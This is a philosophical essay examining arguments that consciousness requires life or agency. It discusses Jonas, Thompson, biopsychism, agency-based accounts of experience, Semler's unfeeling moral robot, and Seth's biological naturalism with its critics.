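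Michel's example of general anaesthesia is a further difficulty. An anaesthetised patient's body goes on maintaining itself, so the first three steps apply, but the patient feels nothing. A biopsychist can reply that the patient keeps the capacity to feel and has only temporarily lost the use of it. That may be so, but self-maintenance continues throughout the operation, so feeling also depends on something else, which the argument leaves unspecified.

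### Thompson's verdict on biopsychism

Thompson worked closely with Varela and would like the argument to succeed. His version starts from the enactive account of life, in which an adaptive system that precariously maintains itself responds to things as good or bad. A living cell is the simplest chemical example. The second premise is that this sense-making implies motivation and affect, so the organism feels attracted or repelled and its states are pleasant or unpleasant. It follows from these premises that every organism feels. Thompson thinks the second premise is the problem. People acting for a purpose usually do feel drawn to something or put off by it, but this doesn't show that acting for a purpose requires such feelings.

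He considers two ways to support the premise. One is to show that the concept of responding to value includes the concept of feeling it, but he finds no such entailment. The other is to show that feeling best explains what cells do, which would require it to explain something that regulation without feeling does not.

The biologist Lynn Margulis and the writer Dorion Sagan held that every cell is conscious, because consciousness in its simplest sense is awareness of the outside world. Thompson replies that if "awareness" means only responsiveness, cells have it but it isn't feeling, and that if it means feeling, Margulis and Sagan have stated a conviction without arguing for it. The philosopher Maxine Sheets-Johnstone argues instead that a bacterium that moves itself is aware of itself as distinct from its surroundings. Bacteria may be able to sense the consequences of their own movements,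 but a cell could do that without feeling anything.

Arthur Reber and František Baluška make a bolder claim, that without feeling, behaviour could only be fixed and reflex-like, and that inflexible cells could not have coped with the changing conditions of the early Earth. Thompson asks why adaptive regulation would not be enough to make behaviour flexible, and Reber and Baluška have no good answer. They also point out that drugs that make people unconscious make some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia, unresponsive. This would be real evidence if the drugs always acted specifically on feeling, but critics note that they affect sensation and behaviour in many ways, so a paramecium may stop responding for reasons unrelated to feeling.

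Thompson raises another problem, from within enactivism. Enactivists trace sense-making to autonomy, and they regard autopoiesis as one case of autonomy. A system is autonomous if it is a precarious network of processes that sustain one another. Immune systems and insect colonies may also be autonomous, yet hardly anyone thinks of them as individuals that feel. If all organisms feel, it must be because of something insect colonies lack, and the argument as it stands includes no account of what that is.

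If bacteria feel, the cells in a human body might too. Reber and Baluška think they do, and that their feelings contribute to those of the whole person, who doesn't notice them separately. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's remark that we hear the roar of the sea by hearing every wave, though we can't pick out any single one. But the waves all reach one listener, whereas a body made of feeling cells would contain trillions of separate subjects, and nobody has explained how their experiences would combine into the experience of one more.

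Thompson does see some merit in simply assuming that cells feel. If the assumption led to new models and experiments that improved our understanding of life, that would count in its favour. This is reasonable, provided the new models do better than models in which cells only regulate themselves.

Thompson does not conclude from this that only animals feel. He leaned towards that view in 2004, when he gave three reasons for doubting that cells are conscious, but by 2022 he found none of them compelling. The first was that being conscious of something involves being able to form intentions about it. He now thinks this confuses having a feeling with recognising it as one's own. The second was that the kind of self-awareness found in experience probably needs a nervous system, but this assumes that a swimming cell has no sense of its own movement. The third was that the body's unconscious processes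 would be hard to understand if cells were conscious. He now thinks this fails to distinguish free-living cells from cells that are parts of a larger organism.

Another argument for the animals-only view comes from the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who observe that people and animals can evaluate stimuli and coordinate their movements unconsciously. These are among the abilities that supposedly show feeling in bacteria. Thompson answers that a person's unconscious adjustments take place in a being that is conscious overall, so we can infer little about bacteria from them. This reply blocks the inference that bacteria feel nothing, but the observation still weakens the case for biopsychism. If evaluation can go on unfelt even in a creature that has feelings, it is harder to believe that feeling consists in evaluation.

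Parts of the debate rest on impressions. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith considered bacteria at length and decided that "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Margulis once showed Thompson her films of bacteria and other microbes, and he has no difficulty seeing feeling in these organisms. He considers both the case for biopsychism and the case for restricting feeling to animals inconclusive. Researchers need a theory of consciousness to find out which beings feel, but testing such a theory requires already knowing which beings feel.

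Thompson is right that neither side has a proof, but the two views are not equally well supported. Anaesthesia and brain injury show that certain features of the brain matter to human experience, and some animals have brains with similar features. Most of what bacteria share with us continues in a patient under anaesthesia. This is a weak reason to doubt that bacteria feel, since feeling might take a very different form in them, but biopsychists have no similarly strong reason for their view.

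### Whether only life can recognise life

Jonas also argued that "life can be known only by life". He imagined a God who was a perfect mathematician and knew the world only as matter extended in space. He thought this God would see particles coming and going but miss the organism as a self-centred individual. People can recognise organisms, in his view, because they are living bodies themselves and know from their own experience what it is to strive to stay alive.

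The philosopher Renaud Barbaras objects that Jonas finds metabolism in the outside world, finds striving in himself, and projects the second onto the first without justification. Hverven and Netland think Barbaras has the order wrong, because people meet and recognise living things before they have any theory of metabolism. In *Organism and Freedom*, a manuscript from the 1950s or earlier, Jonas describes tickling a lizard with a stalk of grass to see whether it is alive, and watching a newly planted sapling to see whether it grows. He also came to believe that we learn about our own minds partly through dealing with others, so introspection could not be the starting point. Hverven and Netland admit that Jonas is not consistent, since a few pages after introducing the lizard he says that we see it move but do not see it sense the touch.

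Jonas claims that only a living being could recognise life. Pommier (2017), in *Hans Jonas's Biological Philosophy*, asks whether Jonas's work is phenomenology, which would reveal life as it appears to us, or a metaphysics in which life is a basic principle of reality. The claim about recognition fits phenomenology better. Only someone who can read can recognise marks on a page as a poem, but that doesn't mean the poem can read. Similarly, even if we need feelings to recognise a bacterium as alive, that would not show that the bacterium has any.

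Thompson once relied on Jonas's principle and still thinks it has force for those who accept that philosophy must start from lived experience. On that approach, we can understand life only by drawing on our own feeling of being alive, and this entitles us to attribute such a feeling to all living things. But he concedes that this kind of argument doesn't answer scientific questions, such as whether a bacterium's sensing is pleasant or unpleasant. Extending the feeling to all life also seems unwarranted, because where we get a concept doesn't determine everything about the things it applies to. For example, Jonas believed that we learn about causation from the effort of pushing against things that resist, but even if he was right, the Moon makes no effort when it raises the tides.

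It is also doubtful that the mathematical God would miss so much. Someone who knew where every particle was could notice that some regions keep a boundary while their contents change, and that each boundary depends on reactions inside it. This is close to Maturana and Varela's definition of a living system, which doesn't mention purposes or feelings.

### Unfeeling life

Jonas argued partly from common descent. Since evolution connects us with all other organisms, he thought it would be arbitrary to place the beginning of inwardness anywhere except at the beginning of life. But traits often appear partway through a line of descent, even when each step is small. Bats, for example, descend from animals that could not fly. Even if every organism on Earth did inherit feeling from a common ancestor, that would not show whether organisms that arose separately on another planet had to feel anything.

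The argument from precariousness to feeling relies on what being alive involves, not on evidence that life and experience occur together. It is therefore no objection that evolution would have made them coincide anyway, just as we don't need to survey triangles to know that they have three sides. But an unfeeling bacterium does not seem to be a contradiction in the way a four-sided triangle is. This is a serious problem for the argument if the link is supposed to follow from the concepts.

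Enactivists reply that we can conceive of life without feeling only because we have described life from outside. Thompson argues in *Life and mind* that the usual puzzle about how a brain could produce experience starts by treating the body as mere mechanism, which inevitably makes feeling look optional. Phenomenologists, who study experience as people live it, distinguish the body as a material thing from the body as someone lives and feels it, but insist that these are one body appearing in two ways. Thompson therefore replaces the mind–body problem with what he calls the body–body problem of how a living body can also be a lived one. Weber and Varela make a similar point about cells. A biochemist can describe entirely from the outside how a cell's metabolism and membrane depend on each other, without denying that the cell also has a point of view.

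Thompson (2022) adds that he can stop seeing bacteria as feeling when he has to explain their behaviour, but that he can do the same with animals. Some philosophers say they can do it with people, by imagining "zombies" that behave just like us but experience nothing. Being able to imagine unfeeling bacteria doesn't show that bacteria lack feeling, just as being able to imagine zombies doesn't show that people are unconscious.

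This is correct, but it helps the case less than it seems to. Each of us knows from our own experience that at least one human being is not a zombie. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a bacterium, so we have only the descriptions to go on. To describe the bacterium from the inside, we would first have to know that it feels anything.

The gap also remains when the description of life is not mechanistic. Thompson asks why there couldn't be agents that respond to value without feeling it. The agents he has in mind have purposes of their own and norms by which they flourish or fail, which is how enactivists describe life, yet he still finds that this description doesn't entail feeling. An enactivist could insist that any description that leaves out feeling is, for that reason, a description from outside. But this assumes that feeling belongs in the description, which is what the argument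 was supposed to show.

Biopsychists could give up the claim about concepts and say instead that life involves feeling in the way that water is H2O. The fact that we can conceive of unfeeling bacteria would then not count against them, but they would need evidence. People who think that experience needs life can at least point out that every being known to have experience is alive, even if evolution explains why. Biopsychists can't point to a matching fact about living things, because nobody knows whether most of them feel anything.

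## The case that experience requires an agent

Jonas and the enactivists tried to derive feeling from the nature of living things. Other philosophers start with experience and conclude that anything that has it must be an agent. Their argument has no premise about metabolism or evolution, so if it is sound, it applies to every conscious being, however it came to exist.

The idea comes partly from thinking about sleep. The French philosopher Maine de Biran described sleep as the suspension of the will, and Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, described it as the will's relaxation. *How agency is constitutive of phenomenal consciousness* explains that Husserl noticed that as people fall asleep, their striving and the appeal of the things around them fade together, so that even a delicious dish no longer tempts them. He thought this process reached its limit only in dreamless sleep,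 whereas Maine de Biran thought the will was already absent in dreams. But tiredness might weaken the will and dim experience separately, so an argument that experience needs the will has to explain what the will contributes to it.

### Two arguments about being awake

O'Shaughnessy (2000), in *Consciousness and the World*, offers an answer, though he uses "consciousness" to mean being awake and aware of the world. Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, approves of this usage and notes that dreams then count as experiences we have when we are not conscious. The will that matters to O'Shaughnessy is the one that directs thought and attention, since a completely paralysed person can be awake. His argument goes like this:

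1. Being awake requires a synthesis, or drawing together, of experience.
2. Mental action produces this synthesis.
3. So nothing can be awake without the capacity for mental action.

The synthesis places everything in one real world and connects the present with the past and future. Crowther and Soteriou (2017), in *Time in the Dream*, illustrate the connection in time with someone writing a paragraph by hand. Halfway through, the writer needs some sense of what they have just written and what comes next, or they could hardly be writing it on purpose. Dreams lack this continuity, according to O'Shaughnessy. A monster may give way to a football match, and the dreamer has no idea why. In his view, people who are awake can usually follow the course of their own thoughts because they are directing them, though they don't choose every thought.

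The second premise is the weak one. Someone listening to a tune hears each note as following the last without doing anything to connect them, and O'Shaughnessy himself accepts that passive experience also retains the immediate past. He claims that an intention lies behind every change of scene in a daydream, but *How agency is constitutive of phenomenal consciousness* points out that a daydream can move from a football match to tonight's dinner to a film star without anyone apparently directing it. Acting on purpose may well require experience that is connected over time, but that doesn't show that such experience requires action.

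The other argument, which the same paper reconstructs from a 2013 book by Soteriou, holds that waking consciousness is always consciousness of oneself, and that this self is an agent. For example, a mathematician who believes a theorem might decide not to rely on it while she looks for a proof. For the restriction to work, she has to keep recognising that she imposed it, so she is aware of her earlier self as someone who did something. But the thought of leaving the theorem out might simply have occurred to her, without her imposing a rule, and she could still reason in the same way afterwards. The argument is also meant to cover all waking consciousness, and watching the rain does not seem to involve any self-imposed restriction.

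Even if both arguments succeeded, they would show only that being awake requires agency. Dreamers also have experiences, and if O'Shaughnessy is right that the dreaming mind is inactive, those experiences occur without mental action. His theory would then be evidence against the broader claim that all experience involves mental action.

### Experience as a source of reasons

*How agency is constitutive of phenomenal consciousness*, which appeared in the journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* in 2024, revises both arguments so that they cover dreams as well as waking life. It defines agency as the capacity to perform actions, which include habits such as brushing one's teeth but not reflexes such as pulling a hand out of a fire. Its central argument has roughly these steps:

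1. An agent exerts its powers for reasons.
2. Something that guides behaviour is a reason only if the agent is conscious of it.
3. Everything that anyone is conscious of is either a potential reason for exerting a power or the exertion itself.
4. So every experience stands in an essential relation to an agent's capacity to act for reasons.
5. So there is no experience without agency.

"Reason" has a broad meaning here. If a noise leads someone to close the window, the noise is their reason, even if it was a civil defence siren and they should have run. Having a reason does not require reasoning, so a dog can have a reason to search for a bone. Anger can be a reason to calm oneself down, and noticing that one is walking too slowly can be a reason to speed up.

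The synthesis that experience needs is now the connection between reasons and the exertion of power. The paper also drops the claim that the self in self-consciousness is always an agent. A person may only feel the value of something, or wish for it, but in doing so she supplies reasons to herself as an agent. This avoids the objection about the mathematician, because it no longer matters whether she imposed the restriction or it merely occurred to her.

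The problem is the move from the third step to the fourth. Everything visible can be photographed, but things were visible long before there were cameras. Similarly, everything we experience might be a potential reason without experience depending on anyone's capacity to act. The paper claims that the connection is tighter, and that we cannot identify a conscious state without also identifying a potential reason. On this view, identifying the perception of a fierce dog means identifying the dog as a reason to flee. This is plausible for fierce dogs, perhaps because "fierce" already suggests what to do about them. It is less plausible for a grey wall, since we could describe exactly how the wall looks to someone without mentioning anything they might do.

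Pain is a better example for the argument than grey walls, because it gives almost anyone who feels it a reason to do something. Patients who cannot move are not counterexamples, since they may still try to move, which the paper counts as exerting a power even if no muscle contracts, or try to think about something else. A counterexample would have to be a creature that feels pain but has never been able to try anything, including turning its attention elsewhere. That description seems coherent, but coherence alone does not refute the paper, which claims only that agency is instantially constitutive of experience, as extension is of colour. The paper still needs a reason to think that such a creature is impossible. It is not enough to say that pain would give the creature a reason to act if it could act, because the creature is by description unable to act.

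Absorbed perception is harder to classify. A listener absorbed in a piece of music does not seem to be doing anything, but O'Shaughnessy regards attention as an expression of the will, so on his view she is active as long as she attends. Nagel, in The New York Review of Books, finds this a compelling picture of how attention shapes experience, but adds that it may explain what consciousness is for without explaining how a sensation we notice differs in itself from one we don't. Attention can also be involuntary, as when a slamming door attracts it. The listener could presumably stop listening if she chose, which makes her an agent, but it doesn't follow that she hears the music because she is an agent.

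### Whether dreamers do anything

The paper follows Husserl in holding that some agency survives in dreams. Someone who dreams that a mysterious man has shot them may, within the dream, strive to find out who he was. Soteriou (2017), in *Dreams, agency, and judgement*, develops a view on which this striving is not real. On this view, dreaming is imagining, and sleepers lose the ability to control their own thinking. The dreamer only imagines trying to identify the gunman, and imagining an action is not performing it, even for someone who can't tell that they are imagining.

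This view can explain why people report solving mathematical problems in their sleep. They may have imagined some steps of reasoning, and seen the answer only after waking and remembering them. Soteriou suggests that agency returns in a limited form in lucid dreams, where people know they are dreaming and seem to have some control. His conclusions depend on this account of dreams, but he does not argue that it is correct. The alternative also has surprising consequences. Cowan argues in *Moral Responsibility While Dreaming* that if dreamers sometimes express agency, they are sometimes morally responsible for what they do in their dreams.

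If even one dream is passive from beginning to end, experience can occur without any exercise of agency, even if other dreams contain real striving. The paper could answer that agency is a capacity, which a passive dreamer still has. But a person in dreamless sleep has it too, just as a sleeping pianist keeps the ability to play the piano whether or not she is dreaming. If agency is only this capacity, its loss cannot explain why experience stops in dreamless sleep, and that explanation was the attraction of Husserl's idea. The weaker claim that only beings with this capacity ever have experiences might still be true, but sleep no longer gives us much reason to believe it.

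The paper also suggests how agency might give rise to a person's consciousness. It borrows from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system is both differentiated and unified. Perhaps some parts of a brain have tiny experiences that guide behaviour, others have tiny experiences that accompany producing it, and a person's experience arises when the two combine. The paper leaves open whether these tiny experiences exist. If they do, and the parts that have them are not agents themselves, then agency would be needed for the consciousness of whole people and animals, but some experience would exist without an agent.

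### Tracking consciousness by voluntary control

In *The neural correlates of consciousness*, Hohwy objects to looking for consciousness by looking for voluntary control, an approach that may seem natural if experience requires agency. He argues that researchers who do this will find the basis of volition in the brain, which is worth finding, but not the basis of consciousness.

*How agency is constitutive of phenomenal consciousness* replies that Hohwy's objection would succeed if agency and experience were connected only loosely, like the wind and falling leaves. If experience requires agency as colour requires extension, researchers can legitimately use one to track the other. But extension doesn't require colour, so the comparison would at most let researchers conclude that something without agency has no experience. To conclude that a patient is conscious because she follows commands,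 they need the converse claim that anything that acts for reasons is conscious. The paper accepts this claim too, because of its second step, so its reply to Hohwy depends on agency and experience each requiring the other.

The evidence for the second step comes from behaviour that people guide without awareness. In Nagel's example, you are running on a beach, and vision can guide your feet around stones before you are aware of them. It would be odd to call such a stone your reason for swerving. But you also couldn't mention the stone or weigh it against anything else at that moment. The example therefore doesn't show whether a reason has to be something you experience or only something you can use in thinking.

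### Agents that feel nothing

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that moral agents need access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness. They need states whose content is available for such things as memory and reasoning, but they don't need to feel anything. Her main example is an imaginary robot whose designers can give it any sophisticated ability except experience. She asks whether it could act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does.

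Semler begins with intentional action, which on the standard theory requires mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. A traveller who believes that Switzerland is a country may bring her passport to Zurich without there being anything it is like to hold that belief. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Semler adds that simpler kinds of agency do not require consciousness either, so a bacterium's regulation of its surroundings is no problem for her view.

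Acting for moral reasons is more demanding. Semler divides it into noticing what matters morally, counting it for or against an action, and being able to change course accordingly. If the quickest way home would injure a bystander, an unfeeling agent could detect the danger, count it against that route and take the longer one. It would have taken the quick route if nobody had been in the way. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent has to feel moved by its reasons. Semler answers that people sometimes reason their way to the right action when their feelings oppose it, or when they don't feel moved at all.

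Her examples show that particular beliefs and decisions need not involve feeling. But the traveller and the teacher are both conscious people, so the examples do not show that a being could have all such beliefs and make all such decisions without ever feeling anything. Véliz thinks that a moral agent needs at least some acquaintance with pleasure and pain. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness and that her claim is therefore partly speculative. She argues that an unfeeling agent could learn in other ways that pain is bad and why people avoid it, and she asks her opponents to explain what a little pain of its own would add. This is a fair challenge, but her opponents' failure to answer it would not prove her claim.

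Experience might still require an agent even if Semler is right. Her conclusion allows agency without experience, which is compatible with the 2024 paper's main thesis that there is no experience without agency. Colour similarly requires extension, though something can be extended without being coloured. An unfeeling robot that acted for reasons would be compatible with both views. Semler's conclusion does contradict the paper's additional claim that agency requires consciousness. Giving up that claim would undermine the paper's reply to Hohwy, but the third step, that everything we experience is a potential reason or an exertion of power, could survive without it.

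If experience requires an agent, evolution can explain when agents with experience first appeared, and perhaps what experience helped them do, but not why experience requires an agent. Similarly, the history of dyeing can explain when people first wore red cloth, but not why red cloth takes up space. Selection would not have eliminated creatures that felt things but could not act, because no such creatures could have existed. If Semler is also right, agents could have existed for any length of time before one of them felt something, but experience could not have existed before agents did.

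None of this would connect experience with staying alive. The paper's definition of an agent includes the power to act for reasons but not metabolism or self-maintenance. Unless agency requires life, it could still be an accident of history that all the conscious agents we know of are living things.

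## The case for a necessity discovered by science

Biological naturalists don't think it is an accident that all known conscious beings are alive. Jonas drew the connection by reflecting on what it is to be alive, but most biological naturalists expect scientists to discover it, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. If consciousness depends on life in the same way, a conscious being that isn't alive is impossible, even though we can easily describe one.

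The comparison with water suggests metaphysical necessity, but a biological naturalist can make a weaker claim. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, de Weerd explains that people with opposite views about the nature of consciousness can agree that it requires biology under the actual laws of nature. A physicalist might think experiences are certain biological states, as water is H2O. A dualist thinks experience is distinct from the physical world, but might hold that the laws of nature produce it only where those biological states occur. For the dualist, the link is only naturally necessary, like the expansion of heated copper.

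The dualist's version has a separate problem. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* argues that if fundamental laws connect matter with experience, we should expect them to be elegant, whereas laws about living tissue would have to refer to messy biological details. The worry is reasonable but not strong, because nobody has found a law of this kind.

### Searle's version and Seth's two versions

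Searle introduced the term "biological naturalism" for the view that conscious states are higher-level properties of brain processes, and that we cannot reduce them to those processes. The brain produces pain, but a description of neurons firing leaves out how pain feels. The view is about brains, and staying alive is not part of it. Searle accepted that something other than a brain could be conscious if it had the same power to produce experience, but he denied that running the right program would be enough.

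Seth uses the term for a claim about life, which he defends in a weaker and a stronger version. On the weaker, epistemic version, we can understand human experience only in light of our nature as living, self-sustaining organisms. Seth compares seeing with emotion. What we see has a spatial layout and contains objects, as we would expect if vision serves to work out what is there. Emotions feel good or bad, as we would expect if they serve to keep the body in a condition it can survive.

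He also suggests that all other experience may rest on a "ground state", a shapeless feeling of simply being alive. The blogger who wrote about Seth's article thinks this is obvious nonsense, though he admits that he may lack imagination. The idea would be hard to test, since nobody can compare the feeling with not being alive.

The stronger, ontological version is that experience depends on the living material in which it occurs, so a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense. The weaker version could be true without the stronger one. Similarly, we can't understand why the streets in the City of London twist without knowing about the medieval town, but a film studio could build identical streets in a field.

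According to Seth, the material could matter because living matter has intrinsic properties that no description of what it does would capture, or because consciousness depends on functions that by definition involve a particular material, as digestion involves food. He doesn't choose between these explanations, because a property that seems intrinsic at one level may turn out to be a pattern of organisation at a finer level. De Weerd finds that most biological naturalists accept some form of functionalism. They disagree with computational functionalists mainly about how much biological detail the relevant functions include.

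### From explanation to necessity

Seth connects his two versions through the "real problem" of consciousness. Researchers who take this approach try to explain, predict and control the properties of experience by studying the mechanisms behind them, rather than starting with why there is any experience at all. He hopes the mystery of consciousness will fade as they succeed, just as people lost interest in the idea that living things needed a special vital force as biologists explained more of what organisms do. He thinks similar success in explaining experience through features of life would make a necessary relation between life and experience more plausible.

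But explanation, prediction and control are not enough to show necessity. Feathers help to explain how a pigeon flies, examining them can help us predict how well it will fly, and clipping them can keep it on the ground. Yet bats fly without feathers. To show that flight needs feathers, we would have to show that nothing else could do the same job.

Seth's comparison with life has the same weakness. Biologists have very successfully explained life on Earth through the chemistry of carbon, yet Seth allows that a system without carbon might be both alive and conscious. If the success of carbon chemistry doesn't show that life needs carbon, a successful biological explanation of human experience wouldn't show that experience needs life.

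The discovery about water went further, because chemists learned what water consists of as well as why it behaves as it does. They could break it down into hydrogen and oxygen and make it again from the two gases. The equivalent discovery for consciousness would be that an experience is identical to a certain living process. Explaining why emotions feel good or bad doesn't show this, because the explanation starts with a creature that already feels something. Chalmers objects to the comparison with vital forces for a related reason. People who believed in vital forces wanted to know how organisms could grow and reproduce, and a mechanism can answer that kind of question. But the question of why a mechanism should come with experience seems to be of a different kind.

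Learning more about why a feature matters can make it seem less necessary. Humphrey thinks that consciousness requires warm blood. De Weerd describes a test that Birch proposed for such claims. Researchers would choose independent signs of consciousness, such as adapting quickly when the rewarded and unrewarded options swap places, and see whether only warm-blooded animals show them. Suppose only warm-blooded animals did. Humphrey's explanation is that warmth makes nerve cells conduct faster and keeps their speed steady, which allows the feedback loops he thinks produce experience. But as de Weerd points out, speed and steadiness would then be what matter, and a system might achieve both without warm blood.

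Seth therefore needs a reason to think that nothing could replace living material. He argues that the brain has no clear boundary between what it does and what it is made of. Some neurons seem to fire partly to stop damaging oxygen compounds from building up inside them, so a single spike can both carry a signal and protect the cell. Nitric oxide, which also carries signals in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that evolution has left the brain with so many such dependencies that silicon probably could not take over its functions.

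These examples are good evidence that nobody will soon build a working silicon copy of a brain, but weaker evidence that consciousness needs living material. A heart can't beat unless its muscle cells metabolise, yet a mechanical pump can circulate blood, because circulation doesn't depend on everything else that heart cells do. We don't know whether consciousness is similarly independent of some of what brain cells do.

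Seth mentions a kind of measurement that could test whether large-scale brain activity is predictable without information about smaller details such as metabolism. Programmers can predict what their software will do in this way, without knowing what each electron in the computer is doing. If brain activity can't be predicted like this, Seth is right that what brains do is hard to separate from what they are made of. But researchers would still have to find out which of the brain's activities experience depends on.

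The philosopher Tom McClelland doubts that evidence from organisms could settle the matter. De Weerd explains that McClelland distinguishes a shallow explanation, which identifies the physical processes that go with consciousness, from a deep one, which lets us understand why they do. McClelland thinks that without a deep explanation we can't extend what we learn from organisms to artificial systems. De Weerd replies that biological naturalism is too undeveloped for anyone to know how much it can explain. McClelland's standard seems too strict for most questions, since engineers often find out what a device needs without a deep theory, by removing or replacing parts and seeing whether it still works. That method would be hard to apply to consciousness, because if someone replaced the living parts of a brain, no agreed test would show whether experience had survived.

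### Metabolism and brain rhythms

Godfrey-Smith wants biological naturalism without Seth's emphasis on prediction, as he signals in the title of his commentary, *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025). He brings in metabolism to question the thought experiment about silicon neurons, in which the person's behaviour stays the same by stipulation. According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith thinks that the behaviour would change, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine differences in timing all influence how neurons act. If the behaviour changes, we have less reason to expect the person's experience to stay the same.

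*Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) states the general position of biological naturalists, that what a system is made of affects what it does in ways that matter to having a mind. They need not claim that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, while only one is conscious.

On this account, metabolism matters because of its effects on neural activity. That is a reason to doubt that silicon neurons would work like living ones, but it doesn't show that consciousness requires metabolism. If another process had the same effects on the neurons, the argument would give us no reason to think experience had stopped.

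Godfrey-Smith's more specific proposal concerns brain rhythms. Besides the signals that pass from one neuron to another, brains have slower electrical oscillations that can span large areas. Charged particles produce them by moving back and forth across cell membranes, and electrodes on the scalp can detect them. The rhythms affect when neurons fire, and the firing affects the rhythms, but Godfrey-Smith thinks the two are partly distinct.

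The rhythms differ between sleep, wakefulness and anaesthesia, and between relaxed and focused attention. Many neuroscientists think they are only a by-product of more important activity. But in one experiment Godfrey-Smith mentions, researchers used an electrical device on the scalp to bring a slow rhythm into closer synchrony, and the volunteers did better on memory tasks. This is evidence that the rhythms do something, though not that they produce experience.

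Similar rhythms occur in bees, flies and octopuses, and simpler ones occur in jellyfish-like animals that are probably not conscious. Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues used oscillations in the beta range, which also matters in humans, to tell which object a fly was attending to. They then used a reward circuit in the fly's brain to make it attend to an object that would normally have interested it less, and the beta oscillations changed. Godfrey-Smith points out that it would be more convincing to change the oscillations directly and see whether the fly's attention followed.

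He also suggests, more speculatively, that large-scale rhythms may have the right structure to explain experience. Our experience at any moment includes our mood, background sounds and how the body feels, as well as whatever we are attending to, and these rhythms also respond to many influences at once. The idea is attractive, but this similarity is weak evidence for it, because the same is true of things that presumably have no experience, such as the surface of a pond in the rain.

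If Godfrey-Smith is right about rhythms, his theory explains how consciousness evolved and also gives a reason for a necessary link. A computer can calculate an oscillation without its hardware oscillating in that way, so a conscious machine would need different hardware. But the link would be between consciousness and certain electrical activity rather than life. Godfrey-Smith says that suitable hardware would need something like cell membranes but "might not be fully alive".

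### Voltages across membranes

The biochemist Nick Lane looks for the physical basis of feeling in the voltage that even bacteria maintain across their membranes. A bacterium's metabolism maintains this voltage, and the voltage powers its metabolism. As Seth describes the proposal, the voltage gives the cell a single overall reading of its condition in relation to its surroundings. This reading indicates whether things are going well or badly and influences what the cell does next.

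In animals, Lane gives the main role to mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy from food. Mitochondria descend from bacteria, and their membranes produce strong electromagnetic fields. Lane suggests that these fields influence neurons and may contribute to the fields that electrodes detect on the scalp. He also proposes that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate the mitochondrial fields.

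Mitochondria descend from bacteria, which explains where animals got these membranes but not why experience would require them. The proposal about anaesthetics is more relevant to necessity, because it identifies something in living cells that stops when consciousness stops, whereas self-maintenance in general continues under anaesthesia. But a drug that disrupts mitochondria could also reduce the neurons' energy supply, so experimenters would have to show that consciousness stops because the fields are lost, not because the neurons lack energy.

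Even if they could, Lane would still have to explain why the reading is felt. A petrol gauge sums up one aspect of a car's condition, but nobody thinks the car feels its fuel level. Lane can reply that a car runs well with a broken gauge, whereas a bacterium dies without its membrane voltage. That makes the voltage vital to the bacterium, but something can be vital to an organism without the organism feeling it. The argument from precariousness had the same difficulty.

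### Natural selection and valence

Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, make a bolder claim. They argue that nothing could perform the functions of human consciousness without having experience. If so, the zombies that philosophers imagine are impossible. Their argument starts with organisms that natural selection has shaped, and it uses a mathematical description of behaviour. The central condition is:

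```
E_I ∩ E_π = O
```

I stands for the situations in which an organism can still remain fit, and E_I for everything its body could do in them. O is the part of that behaviour that keeps it fit. A policy, π, is a constraint on behaviour, and E_π is everything the organism could do while following it. Under the equation, a policy is correct if the behaviour it allows in those situations is exactly O. For a bacterium, a correct policy might be to keep swimming while the sugar increases and tumble when it decreases.

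Bennett and colleagues argue that natural selection makes some states attractive to an organism and others repulsive, which gives them valence. They think valence comes before any knowledge of objects. An animal learns to group things together because of how they affect it, rather than first identifying something as food and then finding it attractive. More adaptable organisms also learn to classify their own interventions in the world. Bennett and colleagues call the result a first-order self and argue that there is something it is like to have one. In their view, human-level access consciousness also requires modelling other individuals and how those individuals see oneself, which is impossible without a first-order self.

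If Bennett and colleagues are right, Semler's unfeeling robot could not have the access consciousness she gives it, at least at the human level. But the part of their argument about selection explains only how organisms came to have states that attract or repel them. The claim of necessity depends on the further step from having a first-order self to feeling something, and the equation doesn't support that step. A thermostat also responds correctly to hot and cold, and they presume that there is nothing it is like to be one. They can answer that natural selection didn't shape the thermostat, so nothing is attractive or repulsive to it. But "attractive" may mean only that selection has disposed an organism to approach something, and we can then ask, as Thompson does about cells, why an organism couldn't have that disposition and feel nothing.

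The conclusion also wouldn't establish biological naturalism, because it says that certain functions require experience, whereas biological naturalists claim that experience requires life. Bennett and colleagues say that the body is not just a container that a vat or an artificial system could replace. The equation doesn't show this, because it doesn't include metabolism and an artificial system could satisfy it.

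### The commentaries on Seth

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Seth's article with about fifty commentaries and his response to them. Dung's commentary, which the blog post on Seth's article summarises, puts Seth's arguments into a common form:

1. Only living systems can have some feature F.
2. Consciousness requires F.
3. So only living systems can be conscious.

F might be autopoiesis, the electrical fields of mitochondria, or a kind of computation that only certain materials can carry out. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a biological naturalist needs an F for which both premises are true. Dung thinks Seth gives no good reason to believe the second premise for any of his candidates.

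The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Nicholas Shea object that Seth doesn't test whether his features also occur without consciousness. Predictive processing may occur throughout the nervous system, and all organisms produce themselves. Michel adds that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, the quantity Seth uses to connect staying alive with perception. Michel also sees no evidence that unconscious mental processes work on different principles from conscious ones.

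Like Michel's point about anaesthesia, these examples show only that the features are not sufficient for consciousness, whereas biological naturalists claim that they are necessary. Seth already accepts that there can be life without consciousness, "just as there can be wind without a storm". He suggests that the difference may depend on whether an organism combines many signals from its body and surroundings to guide its survival, which some forms of life may not need to do.

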